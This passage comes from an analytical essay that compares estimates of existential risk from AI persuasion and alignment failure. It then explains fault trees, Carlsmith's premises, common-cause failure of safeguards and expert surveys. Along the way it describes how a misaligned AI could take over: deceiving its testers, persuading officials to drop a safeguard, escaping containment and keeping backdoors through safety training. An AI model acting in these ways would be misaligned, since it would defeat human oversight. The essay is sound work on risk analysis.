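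- **Highly competent persuasion (15 per cent).** A person knows that an AI avatar may be lying and can fake videos, and talks to it for as long as they like. There is an even chance that they end up trusting it more than any other source of information, and still do so a few days later.
- **A companion bot (30 per cent).** After some months, there is an even chance that the user has an emotional bond with the bot. It influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls the bot chooses the opinions.
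- **An assistant bot (30 per cent).** The bot is so reliable on everyday matters that there is an even chance the user will trust it over their friends on questions they can't check. They also let it filter their news.

"Possible" here means technically possible with about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in AI, and "first" means at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning. Barnes describes the percentages as "very made-up numbers". One future could contain all three systems, so the chance of getting at least one is between 30 and 75 per cent, depending on how much they overlap. These are not probabilities of catastrophe, because somebody would still have to build the system, many people would have to use it, and society would have to fail to respond.

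The argument that persuasive AI will arrive early is that persuasion works in short conversations and its results are quick to measure. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 30 million ten-minute conversations with human testers. Nobody can collect feedback at that rate on plans that take months.

Barnes also had several reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate. The CIA's MKUltra programme tried to develop extreme forms of manipulation with little success, though she suspects it was badly run. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and political canvassing seemed to have very small effects. The canvassing point is weaker now, because Import AI (2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Persuading someone to donate once is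 still far from winning the lasting trust in her definition.

Others have also predicted that persuasion will come first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. *partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that an AI system with little chance of taking over the world might do better by trying to shift human values, so such attempts could come before any takeover. But a system that does this for its own purposes is already misaligned, so early persuasion can still be part of an alignment failure.

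In a note at the top of the essay, Barnes says she focused too much on which technology comes first. She thinks the bigger danger may be that people solve alignment in a narrow sense but lack the philosophical competence to stop persuasive AI from distorting how they work out their values. That danger would remain after long-term planning arrives, so her three percentages don't cover it.

### Ten times smaller, and a quarter

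Barnes says that persuasion "as distinct from the alignment problem" is ten times smaller, a factor she does not calculate from these percentages. She adds that the two overlap. It might be just as reasonable, she writes, to say that a quarter of the existential scenarios resembling alignment failure will have a significant society-wide persuasion component, that almost all of them will involve some deception, and that the difficulty of training an AI to be honest with its developers will be a key problem.

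Suppose alignment failure has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. By Barnes's figures, persuasion without alignment failure would then have a 1 per cent chance, and a further 2.5 per cent of futures would have both. Persuasion would be present in 3.5 per cent of futures, and five in seven of those would also involve alignment failure. The "ten times smaller" estimate excludes that 2.5 per cent. Deception would be present in nearly all of the 10 per cent.

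The one-quarter estimate may also be too low for anyone who defines persuasion more broadly. It covers only persuasion on the scale of a society, so it probably excludes the grid story, in which a system wins over a few ministers and regulators.

Two readers who commented on the essay thought Barnes had underestimated parts of the danger. One objected that a catastrophe does not require systems as exotic as hers. In this reader's scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, without any charming avatars, and the ideologies of groups that have the technology spread and harden. Accepting this objection would raise the figure for persuasion without alignment failure. The other reader, when trying to imagine a plausible way for a superintelligence to take over, often arrived at a slow takeover of media and culture. Accepting that view would raise the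 quarter but leave the factor of ten unchanged.

### A hundred times smaller

In the forum exchange, a sceptic about persuasion debated a critic who took it more seriously. They first discussed whether an AI that tries to do what its user wants must also fully understand human values. In the critic's hard case, a friend sends you a new moral argument relevant to a decision you are about to make, and your AI can't tell whether a hostile AI has won over your friend and is using them to reach you. Reading such messages could let someone manipulate you, but throwing them away would stop you from discussing moral questions with other people.

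The sceptic hoped that your AI could recognise arguments designed to persuade, or at least present the other side just as persuasively. The critic replied that people fall for bad counterarguments too. Friends might also stop sending you arguments if they expected your AI to talk you into the opposite view.

When the critic asked for numbers, the sceptic gave some and called them very fake. One was that alignment failure is a hundred times more likely than persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe if longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) do nothing about either. The critic found this extreme and gave a ratio of one to five. The critic pointed out that if alignment failure had a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the sceptic's ratio would give persuasion only a 1 in 1,000 chance. The sceptic accepted that figure and defended it in three ways.

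**A chain of speculative steps.** People would have to choose to use AI for intense persuasion, when they could, for example, retire to a life of luxury in small communities. AI would have to be better at persuading people than at defending them, or people would have to refuse the defence. And the result would have to be bad enough to count as existential. If each step had a 10 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. With 30 per cent for each step, it would be 0.3³, or 27 in 1,000. (These percentages are invented, and the sceptic gave none for the steps.)

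The critic had already questioned whether most people would choose well. Many people gain status in their group by showing loyalty to its cause, so they would ask an AI to make them more faithful, and others would copy them to avoid falling behind. The sceptic expected only a few people to lock in their values permanently, and thought this would do little harm if the vast majority did not. The chain also covers only persuasion that people choose to use, whereas a misaligned system could start persuading people who had not chosen it.

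The sceptic guessed that discussing other subjects for as long as persuasion would turn up 10 to 300 more risks that look about as likely. If the risks are about equally likely and no catastrophe counts towards two of them, each can have a probability of at most 1 in 10 (for 10 risks) to 1 in 300 (for 300). The sceptic expected the real figure to be lower, since catastrophe would be certain if every risk reached this limit. If their combined probability were 20 per cent, for example, each risk would have a probability between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,500, a range that includes 1 in 1,000.

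The limit depends on the assumption that the risks are mutually exclusive and on how finely someone divides the list. Merging 300 small risks into 30 larger ones makes the average share ten times as big without changing the total danger.

A society that let persuasion ruin it would probably have other fatal problems, so solving persuasion alone might not save it. The sceptic thought this applied much less to alignment, which is more of a technical challenge. A fairly well-organised society could still get alignment wrong, so solving it might prevent the catastrophe altogether.

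But poor coordination could also cause alignment failures, for instance if companies skip safety tests to beat their rivals. The sceptic allowed for some of this. The more such failures there are, the less solving alignment alone would achieve, and the further the ratio falls below a hundred.

The sceptic broadly agreed with the critic's points and thought that they differed mostly over the numbers.

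### How all the figures can be true at once

A factor of ten, a quarter, a factor of a hundred and a factor of one to five look like four answers to one question. They can all describe the same world. This invented one has 10,000 equally likely futures:

| Number of futures | What happens |
|---|---|
| 750 | Alignment failure causes a catastrophe without large-scale persuasion |
| 250 | Alignment failure causes a catastrophe and uses large-scale persuasion, but would have succeeded without it |
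| 90 | Persuasion causes a catastrophe without alignment failure, but some other problem would have caused one anyway |
| 10 | Persuasion causes a catastrophe that nothing else would have caused |
| 8,900 | No catastrophe |

Alignment failure is present in 1,000 catastrophes and persuasion without alignment failure in 100, which gives Barnes's factor of ten. Large-scale persuasion is present in 250 of the 1,000 alignment failures, which matches her estimate of a quarter. Solving alignment would prevent 1,000 catastrophes (assuming that nothing else would have caused them), but solving persuasion would prevent only 10, which gives the sceptic's factor of a hundred. Persuasion is present in 350 catastrophes in total, so the ratio of catastrophes with alignment failure to catastrophes with persuasion is 2.9, within the critic's range.

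Barnes counted persuasion separately from alignment failure, while the sceptic counted catastrophes that would not have happened without persuasion. The critic gave a ratio before the sceptic had explained that definition, and may have been using a different one.

Whether the three estimates really disagree is clear only when they are on the same measure, such as the sceptic's removal count. Converting Barnes's figures to that count requires assuming that her catastrophes from persuasion alone would not have happened without persuasion. On that assumption, if alignment failure has a removal probability of 10 per cent, persuasion has one of at least 1 per cent, and up to 3.5 per cent if the shared catastrophes needed both causes.

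| Estimate | Removal probability of persuasion, if alignment failure has 10 per cent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1 per cent | 100 |
| Barnes, converted | 1 to 3.5 per cent | 2.9 to 10 |
| Critic, if using the same measure | 2 to 10 per cent | 1 to 5 |

Barnes and the critic could agree on a ratio of three to five. The sceptic's estimate for persuasion is 10 to 35 times lower than Barnes's, a gap too large for definitions to explain. It comes mainly from different beliefs about what would happen if persuasion stopped working. A misaligned system might take over by other means, or it might be stuck without human help. A society safe from manipulation might soon succumb to another danger, or it might use its better judgement to avoid the other dangers too. Barnes's argument about poor collective decisions supports the more hopeful answer because, according to that argument, persuasion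 is a cause of the bad coordination that the sceptic takes as given.

### The value of extra work

The sceptic also compared the value of doing a little more work on each problem, and again arrived at about a hundred. This is a separate figure that happens to be the same. Alignment was a hundred times likelier to be an existential problem, and a piece of work on it in 2021 was ten times likelier to target the right problem, since so little was known about future persuasive systems. But a piece of alignment work was also ten times harder to produce:

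100 × 10 ÷ 10 = 100

The two tens cancel out, and changing either of them changes the result. If work on persuasion were as likely as alignment work to target the right problem, the ratio would be 100 × 1 ÷ 10 = 10. If we also used Barnes's factor of ten in place of 100, the ratio would be 10 × 1 ÷ 10 = 1, so an extra piece of work on either problem would be worth the same. Experiments since 2021 have taught researchers more about how AI persuades people, which should have made work on persuasion easier to target.

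The calculation should not carry much weight in any case, because the sceptic said before doing it that a result favouring persuasion would probably make them distrust the numbers and keep their opinion.

Work on one problem may also help with the other. Barnes expects this of most interventions, and thinks that protecting people from manipulative systems will very probably require progress in alignment. She was most enthusiastic about ways to detect manipulative systems and AI that helps people filter out manipulative content. A method for checking whether a system is honest would be useful against both a commercial chatbot that flatters its users and a misaligned system that lies to its testers. Such a project has no obvious place in a budget divided in proportion to separate estimates of the two risks.

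### Cause or means in later work

Writers on misaligned AI usually treat persuasion as a means to an end. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) calls persuasion and deception key elements in many models of how misaligned systems could cause harm. It describes how training could produce both unintentionally. If developers reward a system for completing many long tasks that involve other people, they also reward it for gaining influence over people, because influence helps with almost any task.

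*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses how a rogue AI could use persuasion to gain power, for example by steering politics towards more data centres and less regulation. It compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something bad for the child. Persuasion would be most effective where power is concentrated, presumably because the AI would have fewer people to convince. Each attempt also carries a risk for the AI, since a person who isn't persuaded may reveal part of the plan.

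*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system could also use persuasion to seize a state, by choosing one or more human proxies and helping them take power, as Lenin and Hitler did without AI. Its author expects that an AI seeking power would find much quicker routes. If so, the catastrophe would be overdetermined, as the sceptic supposed. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, also treat persuasion as a means. The researchers they surveyed had very mixed opinions about which scenarios are riskiest.

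*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes closer to treating persuasion as a cause, because it lists "super-persuasion" among the ways AI could disrupt how people reason. People without good defences may come to believe more falsehoods. But the paper also warns that people may become so stubborn against AI persuasion that they ignore important new ideas. This second harm could occur even if propaganda never changed anyone's mind, and some defences against persuasion could make it worse. Neither Barnes's ratio nor the sceptic's clearly includes this harm.

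This work is not fully independent of Barnes's, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites her essay. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), which proposes laws against harmful AI persuasion, thanks Carl Shulman for many of its ideas, and Barnes says her essay also relies heavily on his ideas. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

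In work on gradual disempowerment, persuasion is at most one contributor among several. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that humanity could permanently lose its influence as changes in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other. The main driver is that machines become more competitive than people at nearly everything, including work, decision-making and companionship. Humanity could lose its influence this way even if no AI seeks power or persuades people to give up theirs.

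*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes in reply, also gives a factor of ten, guessing that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This estimate compares different things from Barnes's, so it doesn't directly support his. If a dictator used AI propaganda to gain permanent power, Barnes would count that under persuasion, but in the notes it would be a concentration of power, which is among the more likely outcomes.

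The notes give reasons to doubt that manipulation alone could disempower everyone. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, so others will copy those who are doing well. Leaders with access to truthful AI would also learn that they were about to lose power, and only a few of them would need to coordinate to prevent it. Both arguments assume that people will want the truth and recognise it. In the author's attempt at the best case for the opposite view, companies sell subtly addictive systems that flatter and manipulate their users, and most people prefer an AI that plays down the danger.

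The notes also argue for postponing work on gradual disempowerment, because it would happen slowly enough for people to study it and respond, with help from better AI. This reasoning may not apply to the slow spread of manipulative chatbots, because Barnes thinks there is probably a point of no return. Once highly persuasive systems are widespread, the people who control them can take over any scheme for guaranteeing that AI is truthful. She therefore thinks people have to build truthful systems and come to trust them before persuasion becomes too powerful, which could happen before there is clear evidence of harm.

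## Fault trees and other structured risk models

The sceptic in that exchange made a catastrophe from persuasion look unlikely by breaking it into three steps that would all have to happen. Someone arguing the opposite could list separate ways persuasion might lead to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both forms. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can't be more probable than any one of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely of them.

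The choice of form can change an estimate substantially. If a catastrophe needs ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is only 11 per cent. If it can happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, its probability is 40 per cent. Most realistic models need both forms, because a route usually has several steps and a step can usually happen in several ways.

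### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a conjunctive model with six premises to estimate the risk that AI systems with the wrong objectives take power from humanity by 2070. The percentages are his personal degrees of belief, and each assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans | 65% |
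| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
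| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. A product of six numbers can double without a dramatic change of mind about any of them. For example, raising the third premise from 40 to 55 per cent, the fourth from 65 to 75 and the fifth from 40 to 50 would be enough. (These increases are invented.)

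The multiplication is exact as long as each probability assumes the earlier premises. Carlsmith mentions the worry that people find it hard to imagine those premises being true. A reader who gives the fifth premise a low probability may be picturing today's world instead of one in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Taking that damage into account could raise the reader's estimate, because the systems would have proved powerful, or lower it, because everyone would have been alarmed. Carlsmith thinks early failures might well lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans, and that these could be enough to avert catastrophe.

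Persuasion and deception both affect Carlsmith's chain in several places, though neither is itself a premise. He includes persuasion among the tasks that bring power, and later among the ways a misaligned system could get people to work for it. He lists deception as a factor that makes people more likely to deploy a dangerous system. If a reliable lie detector for AI lowered the probability of the fourth premise from 65 to 40 per cent, the total would fall from 5.1 to 3.2 per cent. If the detector also helped people catch misaligned systems later, and so lowered the fifth premise from 40 to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 1.6 per cent. Estimating how much deception contributes to Carlsmith's total therefore requires reconsidering every premise it affects.

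### Sotala's alternative routes

Three years before Carlsmith's report, Kaj Sotala objected to the field's reliance on a single story, in which a research group builds an AI with general intelligence that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. His *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) argues that any one of several failures could lead to disaster. His summary of it, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, gives two reasons not to rely on one story. Analysts may overlook the other routes, and critics can rightly complain that a very specific scenario depends on too many details all being true.

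For example, an AI might not need to be superintelligent to do enormous damage. One or two "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, could be enough, even if it were mediocre at everything else. It might not need to escape either. Its makers could release it for profit, because they were confident it was safe, or because they were desperate. It could also be in charge while officially confined. Sotala imagines an AI that only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

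Sotala arranges these alternatives in a table and makes scenarios by combining entries from it. Social manipulation appears in the table twice, once as a crucial capability and once as a way to escape, so two scenarios that look separate may both depend on an AI's ability to manipulate people. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala had already pointed out that his routes to a decisive advantage were not mutually exclusive. An AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could also find a way to suddenly gain much more.

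### What a single chain leaves out

Carlsmith's chain covers more than the standard takeover story. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or a single dominant AI, because the fifth premise concerns the combined effect of all power-seeking systems. Some of Sotala's scenarios still fall outside it. In one, many weak, misaligned AIs attack early because each expects a stronger rival to win if it waits. They do catastrophic damage before people regain control, which would satisfy Carlsmith's fourth premise but not his fifth. In another, companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. This scenario belongs in the chain only if the systems seek power in ways nobody intended.

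Carlsmith examines one specific worry and accepts that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways. Given his own beliefs, his 5 per cent is therefore a minimum for all existential risk from AI by 2070. It is hard to say how much the other routes would add, because many of the dangers missing from his list of premises are risk factors within the same scenario. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues make competitive races one of their four sources of catastrophe, but Carlsmith treats competition as a reason why someone might use a dangerous system despite the risk.

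Suppose an analyst gives AI races a 4 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and three-quarters of that probability comes from races in which a company rushes a power-seeking system into use. Carlsmith's 5 per cent already includes those cases, so the analyst should add only the remaining 1 per cent, which might come from wars between obedient AI systems, and get 6 per cent instead of 9. The same test applies to persuasion. Carlsmith's estimate already includes a misaligned system that gains power by persuading people, but not a dictator who uses AI for propaganda.

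### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A fault tree combines both forms in one diagram. The failure the analyst wants to explain goes at the top, with its causes below it and their causes below them. An AND gate means that everything directly below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of those things is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* names the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the method. That study broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined them. It also used event trees, which start from an initial fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails.

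Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world and then causes a global catastrophe. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions:

- Self-improvement of this kind is possible.
- Somebody creates an AI that can begin it.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
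- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nobody deters the AI from acting on them.

Further down, the tree has OR gates. For example, the first self-improving AI could have a new design, be a copy of a whole human brain, or be of some other kind. Copying a brain is another AND gate, because it requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running a simulation.

The gates give alignment failure and persuasion very different roles in this tree. Alignment failure corresponds roughly to the fourth condition, which lies under an AND gate, so preventing it would prevent every catastrophe in the tree. Persuasion and deception appear much lower, as ways for a superintelligence to get past whoever guards it. Even if people were impossible to persuade or trick, it could exploit a channel that the designers had not thought of, or its makers might never have tried to contain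 it. These roles depend partly on the choice of top event. In a tree for "a permanent dictatorship established with the help of AI", persuasion might lie under the AND gate, while alignment failure might be optional or missing.

Confusing an AND gate with an OR gate can change a fault tree's result more than getting a probability wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the measures for confining a superintelligence fail. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. If each safeguard has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75 per cent under the first version and 25 per cent under the second. They probably meant the second, since an AI that never became superintelligent would need no further containment.

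Barrett and Baum leave one gate in the tree undecided and label it "AND/OR?". It covers four kinds of safety measure that people could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself, including safe goals and goals that stay stable. Nobody knows whether one successful measure would be enough or whether all four are necessary. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The probability that safety fails is then 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, if one success is enough, and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, if all four must succeed. Barrett and Baum suggest giving a probability to each possible gate, so that the final estimate includes uncertainty about the tree's structure.

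The fault tree includes no probabilities, because many of the values are so uncertain. Adding them would also require accounting for causes that appear in more than one branch. The tree repeats the same five possible failures, such as a flawed theory or a coding error, under three approaches to making goals safe. Each failure can happen before or during self-improvement, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 places where safety research might help. Very fast self-improvement is another shared cause. In the containment branch, it leaves no time for humans to intervene, and in the goal-safety branch, it rules out training the AI towards safe goals as it grows. A calculation that treated these two branches as independent would not account for one event affecting both.

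### Two routes that both need deception

In an invented example, two routes to catastrophe both require an AI system to deceive its developers, which has a probability of 0.5. If it does, it can cause a catastrophe by taking over a power grid, which needs one further event with a probability of 0.2, or by sabotaging a weapons system, which needs a different further event with a probability of 0.1. All three events are independent.

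Each route has a simple product:

grid: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

weapons: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Adding them gives 0.15, which is too high because it counts the futures with both disasters twice. A correct calculation uses the probability of the shared step, 0.5, only once. The chance that at least one of the further events happens is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, so the chance of at least one disaster is 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. Subtracting the overlap from 0.15, as in inclusion–exclusion, gives the same answer.

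The error is small because the further events are fairly unlikely. If their probabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, adding the routes would give 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. But the total can't exceed 0.5, the probability of deception, because neither catastrophe can happen without it. The correct total would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.47.

### Two safeguards that deception can defeat

The error is in the opposite direction, and can be far larger, when the shared step defeats safeguards. Suppose a dangerous system can cause a catastrophe only if both the developer's safety tests and a regulator's review fail. The system has a 0.08 chance of deceiving everyone who examines it, in which case both safeguards fail. Otherwise, each safeguard has a 0.02 chance of failing for its own reason, such as a lost file or a badly designed test.

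Each safeguard fails with a probability of 1 − (0.92 × 0.98) = 0.0984, or about 10 per cent. An analyst who knew only this figure and assumed independence would calculate the chance that both fail as

0.0984 × 0.0984 ≈ 0.0097

or less than 1 per cent. But the safeguards fail together whenever the deception succeeds, so the correct figure is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.080

This is more than eight times as high. Almost all of the danger comes from the shared cause, and the separate faults contribute less than 0.5%.

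Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, uses the same structure to show that even a small shared cause can account for most of the probability that two barriers fail together. It recommends making the barriers different in kind, for instance by having them measure different physical quantities or use different power sources.

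Adding a third safeguard of the same type would do almost nothing in the example. A calculation that assumed independence would put the risk at about 0.001, but the real risk would stay at 0.080. A crude safeguard that deception cannot defeat would be much more useful. Even if it failed 30 per cent of the time, it would reduce the risk to 0.0804 × 0.3, or about 0.024. In the grid story, the rule that an engineer must approve each instruction was this kind of safeguard because it could limit the system's power even after the system had fooled its testers. But the system then persuaded the officials to drop the rule, and other safeguards that deception cannot defeat may share this weakness to persuasion.

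Shared mechanisms matter most when safety depends on several defences, because overlooking a weakness the defences share can make a system look many times safer than it is. Overlooking a step shared by several routes to catastrophe is a smaller error, which makes the estimated total risk somewhat too high.

### How often defences fail together

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), tested whether independently written versions of a program would rarely make the same mistake. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They also found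 substantial shared failure, though their work has not yet been peer reviewed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. This matters to any company that plans to have one AI check another.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether methods for making AI safe would fail together. If ten methods each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, their failures are independent, and only a failure of all ten is dangerous, the risk is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with one method. Real methods lie between these extremes, so Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make them fail.

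The methods include training on human feedback, debates between AI systems before a human judge, and changing a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty. The seven conditions include developers refusing to accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires, and AI capabilities rising so suddenly that methods that worked on weaker systems stop working. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the methods share many ways of failing but also have notable differences. They recommend that researchers often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails when the others do, as in the example of the crude safeguard.

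This comparison is theoretical and doesn't measure how often the methods fail together. Experiments provide some evidence for individual cases. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on a language model with a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could still fail to remove the behaviour.

The four layers of protection that Cappelen and colleagues describe are less vulnerable to this mistake, because each layer's probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But whoever estimates the probabilities still has to apply that condition. Someone who gives oversight a 90 per cent chance of working should ask whether they would give the same figure after learning that alignment had failed and the systems were hiding it.

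### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Barrett and Baum put an "other" box under many of their gates for causes they had not identified. These boxes make the tree logically complete, but nobody knows what probabilities to assign to them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this problem as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk from AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those someone has imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who relies only on past events will underestimate the danger if worse things are possible.

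One proposal is for one group to write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate their probabilities and costs. The results would go to decision-makers, and the process would then repeat. The model for this is a US programme that makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. Insurers must estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although nothing like it has ever happened there.

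To describe the losses, Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model. It treats the number of catastrophes in a period as random and gives each a random cost:

total loss = cost of event 1 + cost of event 2 + … + cost of the last event

Carpenter and colleagues point out that assigning probabilities in the usual way requires events that are distinct and that someone can describe. No one can describe a catastrophe that no one has imagined, and AI scenarios that share steps may not be distinct. If underwriters priced "an AI deceives its regulators" and "an AI seizes a power grid" as separate events, they would charge twice for the futures in which both happen.

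*Dark Speculation* describes a process for making estimates and does not claim to predict the future. Carpenter and colleagues expect that repeating the process will move more catastrophes from the unimagined category to the imagined one. They also expect it to curb both excessive pessimism and complacency, because implausible steps are easier to see in a detailed story. They accept that some uncertainty will remain.

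### Modelling dependence directly

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 workshop report, explains that the nuclear industry's methods don't transfer easily to AI because they assume engineers can specify most failures in advance. A general-purpose AI system can fail in unexpected ways and hide its errors. The report describes one adaptation that traces pathways from an AI system's features to social harm and gives each risk a band instead of a single probability.

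The report also compares two current proposals, one that estimates the risk of written scenarios and one that uses Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. In the example with two safeguards, an arrow would run from "deception succeeds" to each safeguard. An analyst would enter the chance that each safeguard fails with and without deception, and the network would give the correct probability of 0.080.

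Analysts can also update such a network with new evidence. Before anything goes wrong, the chance that the regulator's review fails is about 10 per cent. If investigators find that the developer's tests failed, that chance rises to 0.0804 / 0.0984, or 82 per cent, because the most likely explanation is that the system deceived the testers. An analyst who assumed the two failures were independent would leave it at 10 per cent.

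The drawback is that someone has to supply many probabilities. An event with ten possible causes needs up to 1,024 (2¹⁰), one for each combination of causes. The workshop report notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. It does not propose a complete model of any risk, and it covers only some kinds of loss of control and catastrophic misuse through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not cover political persuasion by human groups, so even a good answer to its questions would not show how that risk compares with alignment failure.

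### Against a single equation

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, argues against combining all the dangers in "one universal risk equation". One version would multiply factors like an AI system's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world, making the risk zero if any factor is zero. But a chatbot with no autonomy could still help a terrorist, so the equation would give the wrong answer for misuse even if it worked for a rogue AI.

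The Sienickis instead write a separate function for each of four pathways: autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition. Misalignment depends on autonomy and strategic skill, while misuse depends on the harm people intend. Capability, access and the weakness of safeguards appear in all four. Adding up the four scores would therefore count some weaknesses more than once, and the Sienickis leave open how to combine them. They give no numbers. They also warn that safeguards that rely on the same institutions, infrastructure or information may fail together.

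They do offer one equation that holds for any set of pathways, because it only keeps track of outcomes:

existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes existential) + chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe

The last term covers cases such as a slow and permanent loss of human influence without a disaster. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, one catastrophe in five becomes existential, and the last term is 1 per cent. The total is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

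Looking at only one part of this equation can make a good policy seem harmful. In 100 hypothetical futures, 10 contain a catastrophe, and 2 of those become existential. A safeguard prevents 6 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the existential ones. Of the 3 catastrophes that remain, 1 is existential, so the share that becomes existential has risen from 20 to 33 per cent even though the number of existential catastrophes has fallen by half.

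## Expert surveys that rate risks side by side

Incident records can't supply numbers for the Sienickis' equation when the events have never happened. Carlsmith and Barnes relied on their own judgement. Surveys collect the judgement of many people, and a few cover several AI risks at once, with the same threshold and deadline for each. This should make persuasion and alignment failure easier to compare than if the two figures came from different authors. But the answers also depend on how the organisers divide the risks and word the questions.

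### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

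For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 10 points on "catastrophic" thought the risk had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

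The experts rated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. In the first scenario, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the second, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

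These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Experts in this field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
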